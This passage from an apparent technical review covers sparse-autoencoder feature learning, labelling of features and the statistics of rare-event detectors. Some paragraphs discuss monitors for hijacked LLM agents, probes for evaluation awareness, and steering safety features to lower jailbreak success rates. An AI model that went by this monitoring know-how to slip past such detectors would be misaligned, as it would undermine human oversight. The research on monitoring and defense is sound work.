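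Tests of detectors show the same gap. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that read records of an AI agent's tool use rather than its activations. One had an AUC of 0.879, but when 2% of sessions contained an attack, only 7.6% of its alarms were correct. This figure ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on the share of negatives that were hard to classify. In the eleven earlier evaluations they reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases.

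*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors that use activations. One had an AUC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of positives when its designers allowed false alarms on up to 5% of negatives. With a false alarm rate of 5% and a base rate of one in ten thousand, about one in 780 of its alarms would be correct.

### Three million negatives

A very low false-alarm rate is also hard to demonstrate. If a detector's true false-alarm rate is f, the probability that it raises no alarm on n independent negatives is (1 − f)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of f or higher with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%:

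(1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − f) ≈ 3 ÷ f

Showing that a false-alarm rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million negatives with no false alarms, or about 4.7 million with one. The test sets that Kantamneni and colleagues used contained 1,945 examples on average. If half of those were negatives and none raised a false alarm, a test set of that size could only show that the rate was below about 0.3%.

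To count false alarms among the three million unlabelled texts, a researcher only has to check by hand the ones the detector flags and exclude any real positives. However, the texts have to resemble what the detector will process in use, and neighboring tokens from one document are not independent negatives.

The number of known positives limits how precisely we can estimate recall. If a detector catches all ten known cases of a behavior, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its recall is above 74%, and only for cases like those ten.

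### Learning from few positives

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE features help when one class is rare. Since features are meant to correspond to concepts, a probe built on them might need fewer positive examples. They used 113 classification tasks and varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, keeping the share the same in training and testing. They compared a toolkit of five ordinary probing methods with the same toolkit plus SAE probes, using separate data to choose the most promising method for each task. Adding the SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any class ratio.

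SAE probes may have failed to help with imbalanced classes partly because their features were selected in a way that favors frequent ones. The probes used only the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. If two features never fire on negatives, one that fires on 1% of positives has to fire 100 times as strongly as one that fires on all positives to rank equally. But Kantamneni and colleagues did not test this explanation, and SAE probes also failed to help when the classes were balanced.

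The result suggests that switching from activations to SAE features is not an easy way to make better use of scarce positive examples. It is only weak evidence about how probes perform on very rare concepts in practice. A 5% share of positives is 500 times a share of one in ten thousand, and the team scored the probes by AUC, which does not depend on the base rate.

Adding negatives is more promising. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers with one to ten positive examples. Using all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) worked better on average than matching the number of positives, and raised the AUC of the best probes by about 0.05 on both tasks. With 50 or more positives, the advantage in AUC nearly vanished, and on a different kind of spam the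 extra negatives slightly reduced recall.

They also asked a language model to write additional spam examples. Doubling the positives with these examples helped about as much as doubling them with real ones, but increasing them ten- or twentyfold made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to fit the style of the generated text. All these results use balanced test sets and measure recall at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If only one example in ten thousand were positive, about 99% of alarms would be false at that rate, even with perfect recall.

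Despite these problems, probes have an important advantage for rare concepts because the researcher chooses the concept and can oversample it. A random sample would need about 500 million texts to include 500 cases of something found in one text in a million. A researcher can instead search for 500 cases or write them, and training then gives those cases as much weight as the negatives. The researcher can also choose negatives that rule out shortcuts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts that matched in style, length and topic and differed only in whether the wording suggested a test or real use. But someone has to think of the concept first, and the examples they collect may not resemble the cases that occur in practice.

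## Why do feature dictionaries learn common concepts first?

A sparse autoencoder learns its features during training, whereas a researcher building a probe chooses which concept to look for. Whether a concept gets a feature depends largely on how much that feature would lower the average loss, which is proportional to the concept's base rate. A dictionary too small for everything the model represents therefore minimizes loss by covering common concepts and leaving out rare ones. This argument is simple for concepts that are either present or absent, but harder for concepts with a range of values, such as dates, because a dictionary can use many features for one of them.

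### From the loss to the base rate

In symbols, the loss that an SAE's training minimizes is:

loss = average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + f₃(x) + …) ]

As before, x is the activations and fᵢ(x) is the firing strength of feature i. The SAE's reconstruction is x̂, and λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. This version assumes every feature's direction has length one. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary but multiplied each firing strength in the penalty by the length of the feature's direction. Both approaches prevent an SAE from avoiding the penalty by combining weak firing with long directions.

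Suppose that a concept adds a vector of length a to the activations on a fraction p of tokens, at right angles to everything else there. Without a feature for it, the SAE makes a squared error of a² on each of those tokens. With a feature that points in the right direction and fires at strength f, the cost becomes (a − f)² + λf. This is lowest at f = a − λ/2, where it equals λa − λ²/4. The feature therefore saves:

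a² − (λa − λ²/4) = (a − λ/2)² on each token with the concept

p·(a − λ/2)² on average over all tokens

The sparsity penalty does not cause the disadvantage that rare concepts face. It applies only when a feature fires, so a feature for a rare concept adds almost nothing to the average penalty. The penalty does impose a minimum size, because a concept whose size a is below λ/2 is not worth a feature, however common it is.

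Rare concepts are at a disadvantage because the training loss is an average over examples, as variance is. If two concepts are equally large when they appear but one is a thousand times rarer, its feature lowers the loss by a thousandth as much. This matters because researchers fix the number of features before training, so concepts compete for them. With unlimited features, every sufficiently large concept could have one, since each would lower the loss a little.

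### One feature per concept

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of dividing N features among concepts. They assume that each feature serves only one concept and that different concepts lie at right angles to each other. The squared errors of different concepts then simply add up, and so do the penalties:

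expected loss = Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), where n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + … = N

Here pᵢ is the base rate of concept i, nᵢ is the number of features devoted to it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the average loss that remains when the concept is present.

The simplest kind of concept has a single direction and a fixed size of one. When the concept is present, its loss is 1 if it has no feature and λ if it has one, ignoring the small adjustment to f above. A second feature for the same concept would not help. Giving concept i its feature therefore lowers the expected loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), so the best dictionary of N features covers exactly the N most common concepts. A larger dictionary adds the next most common concepts in order.

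Suppose base rates fall with rank i as 1/i^(1+α), where α is positive. The loss from uncovered concepts then falls as 1/N^α, where N is the dictionary size. If α is 0.5, a dictionary ten times as large cuts this loss to about a third. The loss can keep falling smoothly as the dictionary grows, as it does in practice, even though each new batch of concepts is rarer than the last.

A single feature often serves more than one concept. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows in a simplified model that when concepts occur together often enough, an SAE can reconstruct activations better by combining them into shared features. If two concepts of equal size always appear together, one feature pointing along their sum can replace two, and it incurs a smaller penalty because the combined vector is only 1.4 times as long as each part. A rare concept that nearly always accompanies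 a common one may therefore appear in the dictionary only as part of the common concept's feature.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) describes an SAE with 4,096 features in which one feature fired on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and questions about the Transformers franchise. In a dictionary of 131,072 features, the franchise and the electrical device each had its own feature.

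Peng and colleagues also proved a version of "commonest first" that does not assume one concept per feature. It covers any dictionary whose loss is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Such a dictionary of m features must recover every concept whose base rate exceeds a constant times the combined base rate of all concepts ranked below m. The proof requires a suitable limit on how many features fire at once, and every concept must sometimes appear without each of the others. (A further theorem covers cases in which a specific concept always implies a broader one.)

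The theorem guarantees much less than the simple argument suggests. If the base rate of the i-th most common concept is proportional to 1/i^1.5, a dictionary a thousand times as large is guaranteed to recover only ten times as many concepts. Peng and colleagues' simulations recovered many more concepts than the theorem guarantees, so the true number is probably well above this minimum.

Both arguments concern dictionaries with low loss, but an SAE can miss rare concepts even when it has room for them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with 3,200 features, enough for every direction. When the directions varied in frequency, all the SAE designs tested captured only the most frequent ones. Some designs also recovered almost none of the directions when frequency did not vary,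 despite explaining 67% to 73% of the variance. A good reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary is complete, and the training process may need changing.

### Many features on one curve

The simple argument also assumes that a concept is either present or absent. But some concepts have many values that lie along a curve or surface, called a manifold, in the model's activations. The days of the week, for example, form a loop.

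Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs to reconstruct points on a circle. Four features were enough for a rough reconstruction, but SAEs with 8 or 24 did slightly better, because each feature could specialize in a shorter arc. If this "tiling" keeps lowering the loss for a very common concept, adding another feature for that concept can lower the loss more than adding the first feature for a rare one.

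To find out when this happens, they assume that the loss on each concept falls as 1/n^β, where n is the number of features devoted to it. A small β means that extra features keep helping, but only slowly. The outcome depends on how β compares with α, which measures how quickly base rates fall:

| | β greater than α | β less than α |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts covered by N features | proportional to N | proportional to N^((1+β)/(1+α)) |
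| Loss | falls as 1/N^α | falls as 1/N^β |
| Main use of new features | new concepts | finer tiling of common concepts |

If α is 0.5 and β is 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large covers only about five times as many concepts. The share of features that introduce a new concept shrinks toward zero as the dictionary grows.

A single tiled concept can take up most of a dictionary's features. Michaud and colleagues ran a simulation with α at 0.5 in which the most common concept was a manifold and all the others were simple. When β was far below α, a dictionary of 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts.

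Setting β to 0.05 reproduces that figure, and about 97 million of the features then tile the most common concept. Adding one more removes only about a five-billionth of the loss that this concept would cause if it had a single feature. But the concept is also about five billion times as common as the concept ranked three-millionth, so the extra feature lowers the average loss as much as a first feature for the rarer concept would.

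It is not known whether real SAEs behave this way, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. Both exponents are hard to measure. To estimate α, they plotted how often features fire in two Gemma Scope SAEs and found that the frequency was proportional to rank raised to the power −0.57 in one and −0.74 in the other. They take this to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, but under their formula the power equals −(1 + α), which would make α negative. Tiling and bundling also change how often features fire, so these frequencies don't reliably show how often concepts occur.

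The measured value of β depends on the shape of the manifold. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and on the higher-dimensional spheres SAEs could use at least 10,000 features without the loss leveling off. When the points also varied in their distance from the center, the SAEs stopped tiling. They used about two features per dimension, one for each direction along an axis, and extra features hardly helped. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic because real concepts vary in intensity, and they think it is probably the strongest argument that tiling is not a serious problem in practice.

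They also looked for tiling in real SAEs by checking whether features pointed in nearly the same direction, as neighboring tiles should. Few Gemma Scope features were that close to their nearest neighbors. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 features were nearly identical to another feature, but in the one case they examined, the other feature was dead. An SAE for an image network had a larger share of features with close neighbors, though these could be duplicates rather than tiles.

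More recent evidence from a language model makes tiling harder to dismiss. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B. They first showed that the model uses its manifolds, since moving the activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed its predictions smoothly. They then found that an SAE's reconstruction of each manifold kept improving as they included more features, well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. On the manifold of calendar years, most SAEs had some features that fired on years with a particular final digit and others that indicated the decade.

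Real SAEs therefore use more features than necessary for some common concepts. But Bhalla and colleagues did not measure how much each extra feature reduces the loss, or whether those features would otherwise have gone to rare concepts. A few dozen surplus features representing years would make little difference to a dictionary of millions.

### Anthropic's test on Claude 3 Sonnet

In the best-known test of whether common concepts come first, Templeton and colleagues (2024) chose four families of concepts (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) with 100 to 200 members each. They favored concepts with an unambiguous one-word name and a wide range of frequencies. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data, although this method works badly for a few names, such as "lead".

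To look for a concept's feature, the researchers gave the model a short prompt naming the concept and recorded the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature from the texts that activated it. A person then judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the feature responded to. For Richard Feynman, the explanation "mid-20th century physicists" would not count, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just qualify.

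The team did this for three dictionaries. In each, the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature was slightly below the inverse of the number of alive features:

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Alive | Inverse of the alive count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

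Multiplying each concept's frequency by the dictionary's number of alive features made the three curves nearly coincide. They rose gradually from low to high coverage, whereas the simple allocation argument predicts a sudden jump at the cutoff. Some blurring of that jump is expected, because a feature's value also depends on how much the concept contributes to the activations, and counting names measures frequency imprecisely.

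The threshold, which is the base rate of the rarest covered concept, gives a partial check on the theory. Michaud and colleagues' formulas imply that it should fall as 1/N^(1+γ), where γ is the smaller of α and β. The number of alive features grew about elevenfold from the smallest dictionary to the largest. If both α and β had been 0.5 or more, the threshold would have fallen by a factor of at least 38, and the rescaled curves would have been more than threefold apart. The curves nearly coincided, so at least one of the two exponents is probably close to zero.

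This result fits both accounts. In the first, α is near zero, meaning that concepts roughly follow Zipf's law and most features go to new concepts. In the second, β is near zero and α is larger, meaning that common manifolds absorb most of the features. The threshold looks the same in both cases, and three dictionaries are too few to detect a small difference in the exponent.

The test cannot separate the effect of the SAEs' training data from the effect of the model's training data. Rarity could reduce both p and a in the savings formula. Only about 60% of London boroughs had features in the largest dictionary, which suggests that weak knowledge in the model is not the whole explanation.

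The procedure may also have missed some features, because it considered only the five strongest on one token. But this limit offers some protection against chance matches, since Anthropic's test examined five candidates per concept whatever the dictionary's size. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* found that even untrained SAEs matched more labelled concepts as they grew from 128 to 4,096 features, because a larger dictionary offers more candidates.

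### Finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens

If the threshold holds at larger scales, researchers can use it to estimate how large a dictionary must be to find a given concept. Templeton and colleagues estimate that finding a concept present once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion alive features, 83 times as many as their largest dictionary had. If 65% of the features were again dead, the dictionary would need about 2.9 billion features in total.

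The amount of data would also have to grow. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE must encounter each concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the data needed is proportional to the number of features. Training compute is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. With 83 times as many features and 83 times as much data, training would take about 6,900 times as much compute. Learning a concept a thousand times rarer than the current threshold would take a million times as much.

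In an informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argued that the vast majority of a model's features could be too rare for current methods to find. The largest dictionary had features for some San Francisco neighborhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Each neighborhood presumably has at least a hundred such places, which suggests that the model contains at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary found. Olah compared the missing features to dark matter and wrote that, without a much more efficient method, it may be "effectively impossible" to find features rarer than some level.

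Olah's estimate assumes that every coffee shop has its own feature. A combination of other features could carry the same information, as with the boroughs, but someone searching the dictionary one feature at a time would be unlikely to find that combination.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of Anthropic's threshold test on a newer language model. In the closest later work, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 90 million texts, using two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and the open llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single list of numbers, so a base rate here is a share of texts rather than of tokens.

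If larger dictionaries extend the same list of common concepts, the features of a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. About 73% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAE for the Gemini model reappeared in every larger SAE, as did 69% for the Llama-based model. Features that fired more often were more likely to persist. The larger dictionaries kept a similar number of broad features and added a longer tail of specific ones.

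Larger SAEs do more than split features into finer ones. Templeton and colleagues saw a San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary become two in the next and eleven in the largest, but the larger dictionaries also contained earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest. Peng and colleagues found that broad features could disappear as a dictionary grew and then return. The feature for words beginning with "a", for example, became less accurate at intermediate sizes and recovered at larger ones. This dip vanished when they let the smaller SAEs use as many features per text as the largest, so an overly strict sparsity limit may have caused it.

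Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs on different collections of text while keeping the embedding model the same. Between 26% and 59% of the directions in one SAE had a match in another, and features common in both collections were more likely to match. Like the earlier comparison of SAEs fitted on web text and chat data, this suggests that the frequencies in the SAE's data matter even when the model is unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, concludes that anyone comparing a general SAE with a specialized one should report the data used to train each, because an apparent advantage in design may be an advantage in coverage.

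Still, none of this measures how common a named concept must be before a dictionary learns a feature for it. A feature's persistence shows that different dictionaries learn it, but the feature could represent a bundle of concepts rather than a single one.

Evidence from an older model, GPT-2 small, also suggests that SAEs reconstruct common text better. Dooms and Wilhelm found that the more frequent a short token sequence was, the smaller the SAE's error on it and the fewer features fired. One would expect this if the dictionary had features devoted to common sequences.

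### Why "the" does not fill the dictionary

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* that dictionaries do not consist mostly of features for words like "the" and "of", even though they learn common concepts first. The researchers searched 3.9 million features from six language models for ones that respond almost exclusively to a single word. To qualify, a feature had to fire at least 30% less strongly on its second-ranked token than on its top one, and at least 60% of its twenty strongest activations had to be on the same word.

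Single-token features favored words of medium frequency. Words ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency accounted for 66.5% of these features, 2.5 times the 26.7% in the comparison. Of 26,594 single-token features, 52% responded to ordinary nouns, 8.4% to proper nouns and only 4.6% to function words such as "the". Cho and colleagues tested whether the features were spread evenly over the vocabulary, in proportion to word frequency, or in the same way as features that respond to many tokens, and rejected all three possibilities.

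This rules out the idea that words receive features in proportion to their frequency, but Michaud and colleagues' argument does not imply that either. For simple concepts, it implies that every word above a frequency cutoff gets one feature and the rest get none. If a dictionary had one single-word feature for each of the 10,000 most common words, 90% of those features would be for words outside the top 1,000.

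Function words may even have more features per word than ordinary nouns. Cho and colleagues counted 1,225 features for function words and 13,827 for ordinary nouns, but English has only a few hundred function words and many thousands of nouns. Deleting a function-word feature also did more damage on average, noticeably changing the model's score for the word in 38% of cases, compared with 13% for nouns.

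The definition probably also excludes some features for very common words. If an SAE represents "the" with several features, each responding to it in a different context, some may also fire on "a" or "this" and fail the test. The number of features that qualify depends heavily on how strict the definition is. Cho and colleagues found only 364 single-token features across all twelve layers of GPT-2 small, 91% of them in the first layer. Using SAEs from the same collection, Dooms and Wilhelm found that a single token could activate 76% of the features in one later layer, though other tokens may activate some of those features too.

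The number of single-token features also depends on how researchers trained the SAE. At a similar model size, single-token features were 46 times as common in a Gemma Scope collection as in Llama Scope, a collection for Llama models, although the underlying models also differed. A count from one collection is therefore weak evidence about dictionaries in general.

Some features don't correspond to a common word or phrase. Dooms and Wilhelm ran the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens through GPT-2 small, and a minority of the features in a later layer activated on none of them. Those features showed more interesting semantic behavior than the rest.

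## Why do top-activating examples repeat the same words, and does reweighting help?

People and language models label features from a few short passages in which one phrase often recurs, so a feature that responds to a topic can be mislabeled as responding to a word. Giving common words less weight can reveal the topic, but some weighting formulas still favor words like "the", and others favor typos. Sometimes the feature does respond to a single word, and the repetition is accurate.

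### How researchers collect and label examples

To find a feature's top-activating examples, researchers run a large body of text through the model, record how strongly the feature activates on each token, and keep the passages with the highest peak activations. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a typical version of this method. It takes stored examples from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, ranks them by peak activation, removes duplicates that differ only in capitalization or spacing, and keeps up to 12. Each example includes at most 18 tokens on either side of the one with the highest activation. Markers highlight that token and any stretch that reaches at least 60% of its activation.

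A language model then usually writes the label, because there are too many features for people to read. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built an open-source tool for this and estimated in 2024 that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300.

Several of these steps favor repeated words. Passages that share a phrase tend to produce similar activations, so when one ranks near the top, others often do too. Removing exact duplicates still leaves both "going to the store" and "went to the store" in the list. A window of 37 tokens is long enough to show a phrase but often too short to show what a document is about. The markers draw attention to the words where the feature's activation peaks, even if the surrounding topic caused the activation.

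### What the strongest examples leave out

A feature's strongest examples often don't represent its other firings. EleutherAI compared labels written from the top 10 to 40 examples with labels written from a sample across the whole range of activation strengths. The labels from the top examples were narrower and fit the feature's weaker firings less well. The comparison somewhat favors the broader sample, because the test examples also came from the whole range.

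*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) found a similar problem in image models. In one demonstration, a bias that the model had learned was visible in examples with mid-range activations but not in the top-activating ones. We would expect this if the biased association raises the activation somewhat, but rarely enough to put an example among the strongest.

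A feature's maximum activation is sometimes an artifact. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes features that reach their listed maximum only on the marker at the start of every text. One of them, labelled as responding to monetary values, had an activation of 156.0 there. Activations on this marker can be orders of magnitude higher than on ordinary text, so dividing such a feature's range into equal bins would put nearly all the ordinary text in the lowest one.

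Top-activating examples are still worth examining. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studied a feature that fires when the model should predict "board" because "board" followed the same word earlier in the text. The strongest activations were highly specific to this situation, while weaker ones included many apparent false positives. Some of these were looser repetitions that the researchers' simple check had missed. Others may have occurred because the dictionary, with about 16,000 features, was too small to give every pattern its own feature. Most of the feature's total activation came from genuine cases, and strong activations affect the model's predictions more than weak ones. The top examples can therefore be a good guide to a feature's main effect even if they don't represent its typical firing.

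Top-activating examples, however many, cannot establish what a unit represents without further assumptions about the network. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) argues that networks can be built whose most activating images are misleading, but this theoretical result does not show how often that happens in normally trained networks.

Some features can be understood only by their effect on the output. EleutherAI found one in the small model Pythia that fired on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation with nothing obvious in common. A language model could not label the feature from its top-activating examples. But the words whose probability it raised most were "her", "she" and "herself", which suggested that it promotes female pronouns. Down-weighting common words in the examples would not have revealed this, because the examples did not contain the pattern.

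### When the repeated word is the right label

A label can also be too general. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), one feature had a Neuronpedia label describing third-person singular verbs, but sentences written to fit that label did not activate it. The feature fired on the word "Hates" in film titles. Sentences written to fit this narrower description produced stronger activations than the maximum listed on Neuronpedia.

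Features that respond to single words are common in some layers. EleutherAI looked for GPT-2 features with at most twenty distinct tokens among the top 80% of their activations. When it placed each of these tokens in a sequence with 19 random ones, a substantial share of the sampled features in the earlier layers still fired, so they did not depend on the context. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest that the most common tokens each get their own feature, while less common tokens share features with others of similar meaning. If so, a repeated common word is often an accurate label, but a feature for rarer words needs a label that covers the group.

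Testing whether activation depends on a word or a topic requires examples that contain one without the other. The scrambled sequences contain the word without the topic, and passages that discuss the topic without using the word would provide the opposite test.

### One topic and many word-level patterns

Wu and colleagues argue that frequency bias arises from how text is structured. They borrow a model in which a writer starts with a topic, represented by a vector c₀, and the topic drifts slightly with each word. At word n, the topic vector is c₀ + ε₁ + … + εₙ, where each ε is a small random step. Words whose vectors point in a similar direction to the current topic vector are more likely to come next. With xₙ for the vector of the nth word, and ignoring terms that normalize the probabilities, the log-probability of a text of N words is roughly:

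log p(text) ≈ Σ xₙ·c₀ + Σ xₙ·(ε₁ + … + εₙ) − a penalty for large steps

The text has one starting topic and N random steps, which Wu and colleagues equate with "linguistic patterns." They conclude that these patterns are N times as frequent as topics. An SAE reconstructs each token separately, and its loss does not reward isolating what the tokens of a text have in common. Wu and colleagues therefore expect SAE features to mix topics with linguistic patterns and to favor the patterns.

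This argument is weaker than it looks because it compares how often topics occur per text with how often patterns occur per word. The topic c₀ affects all N words, as the first sum shows, and an SAE's loss averages over tokens. A topic that runs through one text in a thousand therefore has about the same base rate per token as a word that makes up one token in a thousand. The random steps are also an odd stand-in for linguistic patterns, since nothing in the model makes a phrase such as "used to" recur.

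If a feature responds to both a phrase and a topic, someone who reads five ten-token excerpts may see the phrase five times and very little of the topic. This is because the phrase fits inside an excerpt, while the topic is spread across the whole text.

### Choosing words instead of passages

Wu and colleagues therefore describe each feature with words from a fixed vocabulary instead of passages. They look for the set of words that gives the most information about the feature, and after some simplifying assumptions, the score of a word w for a feature f becomes:

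score(w) = p(w | f) · log p(f | w)

They calculate these probabilities from the word's output embedding, the vector the model uses to score that word as a possible next token, rather than by counting which words make the feature fire. They take the dot product of this embedding with the feature's direction and exponentiate it. Dividing the result by the sum of these exponentials over all words gives p(w | f), and dividing by the sum over all features gives p(f | w).

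The second probability, p(f | w), is meant to correct for common words. If a word's embedding has a large dot product with every feature, the word is weak evidence for any particular one, so its p(f | w) is low. Each word in the vocabulary also counts once, however often it appears in text, so the list cannot fill up with five near-identical phrases.

The experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with 32 layers. The SAE had 65,536 features and was trained on layer 8 activations from 113 million tokens of prompts, with another 12 million tokens set aside for validation. The method being tested selected ten words per feature, while two baselines each selected five spans of up to ten tokens from the validation data. The first baseline, TopAct, takes the spans on which the feature fires most strongly. The second, N2G, also masks words that contribute little to the activation.

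GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, summarized each list. In a separate call, it judged whether the list represented the summary well, and the top two of four grades counted as success. The success rates were:

| Method | Features that fired on the validation data | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 67.4% | 67.0% |
| TopAct | 59.2% | 23.2% |
| N2G | 38.8% | 15.1% |

N2G and the mutual information method produced very different lists. For one feature, N2G returned "CSV" five times. For another, the mutual information method returned words including "previously", "suddenly", "once" and "initially", which GPT-4o-mini summarized as temporal concepts in narratives.

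### Do the word lists describe the features?

The large gap over all features mainly reflects missing examples. TopAct's two success rates imply that only about 39% of the features fired on the validation data. The others had no spans to summarize, so they counted as failures. This is a disadvantage of collecting examples from a small sample, but it does not show that the alternative descriptions are right. Comparing only the features that fired is fairer, and on those the new method led TopAct by 8.2 percentage points.

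The new method's success rate barely changed when features that never fired were included, which implies a rate of about 67% for those features too. The grade therefore hardly depends on whether there was any evidence of what activates the feature. GPT-4o-mini was given only the words and its own summary, not the activations, so it could judge whether a list was coherent but not whether the feature responded to the topic.

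A language model can also find a topic in a miscellaneous list. For example, the list "best", "question", "contributing", "mind", "jazz", "stake", "critics", "critique", "kids" and "awareness" was summarized as "Impact of jazz music on youth and critical awareness". Running the method on random directions would be a useful control, since random directions in BERT seemed to have clear meanings about as often as real neurons did.

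The source of the words also matters. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tested how often the ten words a feature promotes most form a coherent group. In Llama 3.1 8B, they did for almost no features in the earliest layers but for over 50% in the final layer. The pattern reversed when Liu and Deng used the model's input embeddings instead. Early features mostly seem to recognize input tokens, while late ones mostly seem to predict output tokens.

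Layer 8 is only a quarter of the way through Mistral-7B, so word lists based on output embeddings may be much less informative there than in later layers. The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from a different model, and because Liu and Deng's test required words with similar spellings, so the test could reject the varied lists that Wu and colleagues wanted.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether their descriptions help to control the model. They used GPT-4o-mini to identify 141 features related to safety and kept the corresponding directions active while the model answered jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training. This lowered the jailbreaks' success rate from 81.6% to 73.2%, while a prompt reminding the model to respond responsibly lowered it to 73.0%. The model's general helpfulness score was 6.5 without a defense, 6.3 with the prompt, and 6.0 with the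 safety directions kept active.

The same procedure gave 83.0% with features chosen from TopAct's descriptions and 80.6% with N2G's. This suggests the word lists were better at finding directions that affect safety, possibly because output embeddings estimate which words a feature promotes, which is closer to the purpose of steering than the text that activates the feature. But the benefit appeared only at layer 8. At layers 16 and 24, steering with the new descriptions slightly raised the attack success rate, to 83.6% and 82.6%. Comparing against the same number of randomly chosen features would show how much the descriptions contributed.

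### TF-IDF and pointwise mutual information

Search engines faced the problem of common words long before interpretability did. In 1972, Karen Spärck Jones proposed giving less weight to search terms that occur in many documents, because they do little to distinguish one document from another. Her weight later became known as inverse document frequency, or IDF. With N documents in the collection, of which n(w) contain the word w:

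IDF(w) = log(N ÷ n(w))

TF-IDF multiplies this by how often the word occurs in a particular document:

TF-IDF(w, d) = count of w in d × log(N ÷ n(w))

TF-IDF gives a weight of zero to a word found in every document, however often it occurs. BM25, a refinement of TF-IDF that corrects for document length, is now a standard way to rank search results. Researchers also use it to choose training data for SAEs and to find the documents behind a model's output.

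Pointwise mutual information (PMI) makes a similar comparison without dividing the text into documents. For a word w and a feature f, it is:

PMI(w, f) = log[p(w | f) ÷ p(w)]

Here p(w | f) is the word's share of the tokens on which the feature fires, and p(w) is its base rate in the whole corpus. PMI is zero if the feature fires on the word as often as expected by chance. With base-2 logarithms, each additional bit doubles the ratio of p(w | f) to p(w). By Bayes' rule, PMI also equals log[p(f | w) ÷ p(f)], so starting from the word or from the feature gives the same value.

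Akiko Aizawa connected the two measures in 2003. The mutual information between documents and words is the average of their PMI, weighted by how often each pair occurs:

I(D; W) = Σ p(w, d) · log[p(d | w) ÷ p(d)]

If all N documents are equally likely, p(d) = 1/N. If a word is also equally likely to have come from any of the n(w) documents that contain it, p(d | w) = 1/n(w). The logarithm then becomes log(N ÷ n(w)), which is the IDF. Since p(w, d) is proportional to the word's count in the document, each term of the sum is proportional to a TF-IDF score. Wu and colleagues cite this link in support of their own objective, but argue that TF-IDF's assumptions about how words are spread over documents do not hold for features.

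Robertson (2004), in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, rejected Aizawa's account as an explanation of why IDF works. It combines probabilities defined over documents with others defined over search terms and words in documents, and it moves between measures of whole distributions and measures of single events without a clear justification. Robertson preferred an older theory from search, which compares how often a term occurs in relevant documents with how often it occurs in the rest. If p and q are these two rates, the weight is:

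weight = log[p(1 − q) ÷ ((1 − p)q)]

This weighting suits features because a researcher knows which tokens activated the feature and can treat them as the relevant ones. When a word is rare among both the activating and non-activating tokens, the result is almost the same as PMI.

### "The", "sabotage" and a typo

Suppose that a feature for sabotage fires on 1,000 tokens of a billion-token corpus. "The" accounts for 30% of those tokens, compared with 5% of the corpus. "Sabotage" accounts for 2% of them, compared with 0.001% of the corpus. A typo that appears once in the whole corpus happens to be one of the 1,000 tokens. The best label is "sabotage", but most of the scores do not choose it:

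| Score | "the" | "sabotage" | Typo | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the feature's tokens | 30% | 2% | 0.1% | "the" |
| PMI, in bits | 2.6 | 11.0 | 19.9 | typo |
| Share × PMI | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.02 | "the" |
| TF-IDF | 4 | 133 | 20 | "sabotage" |

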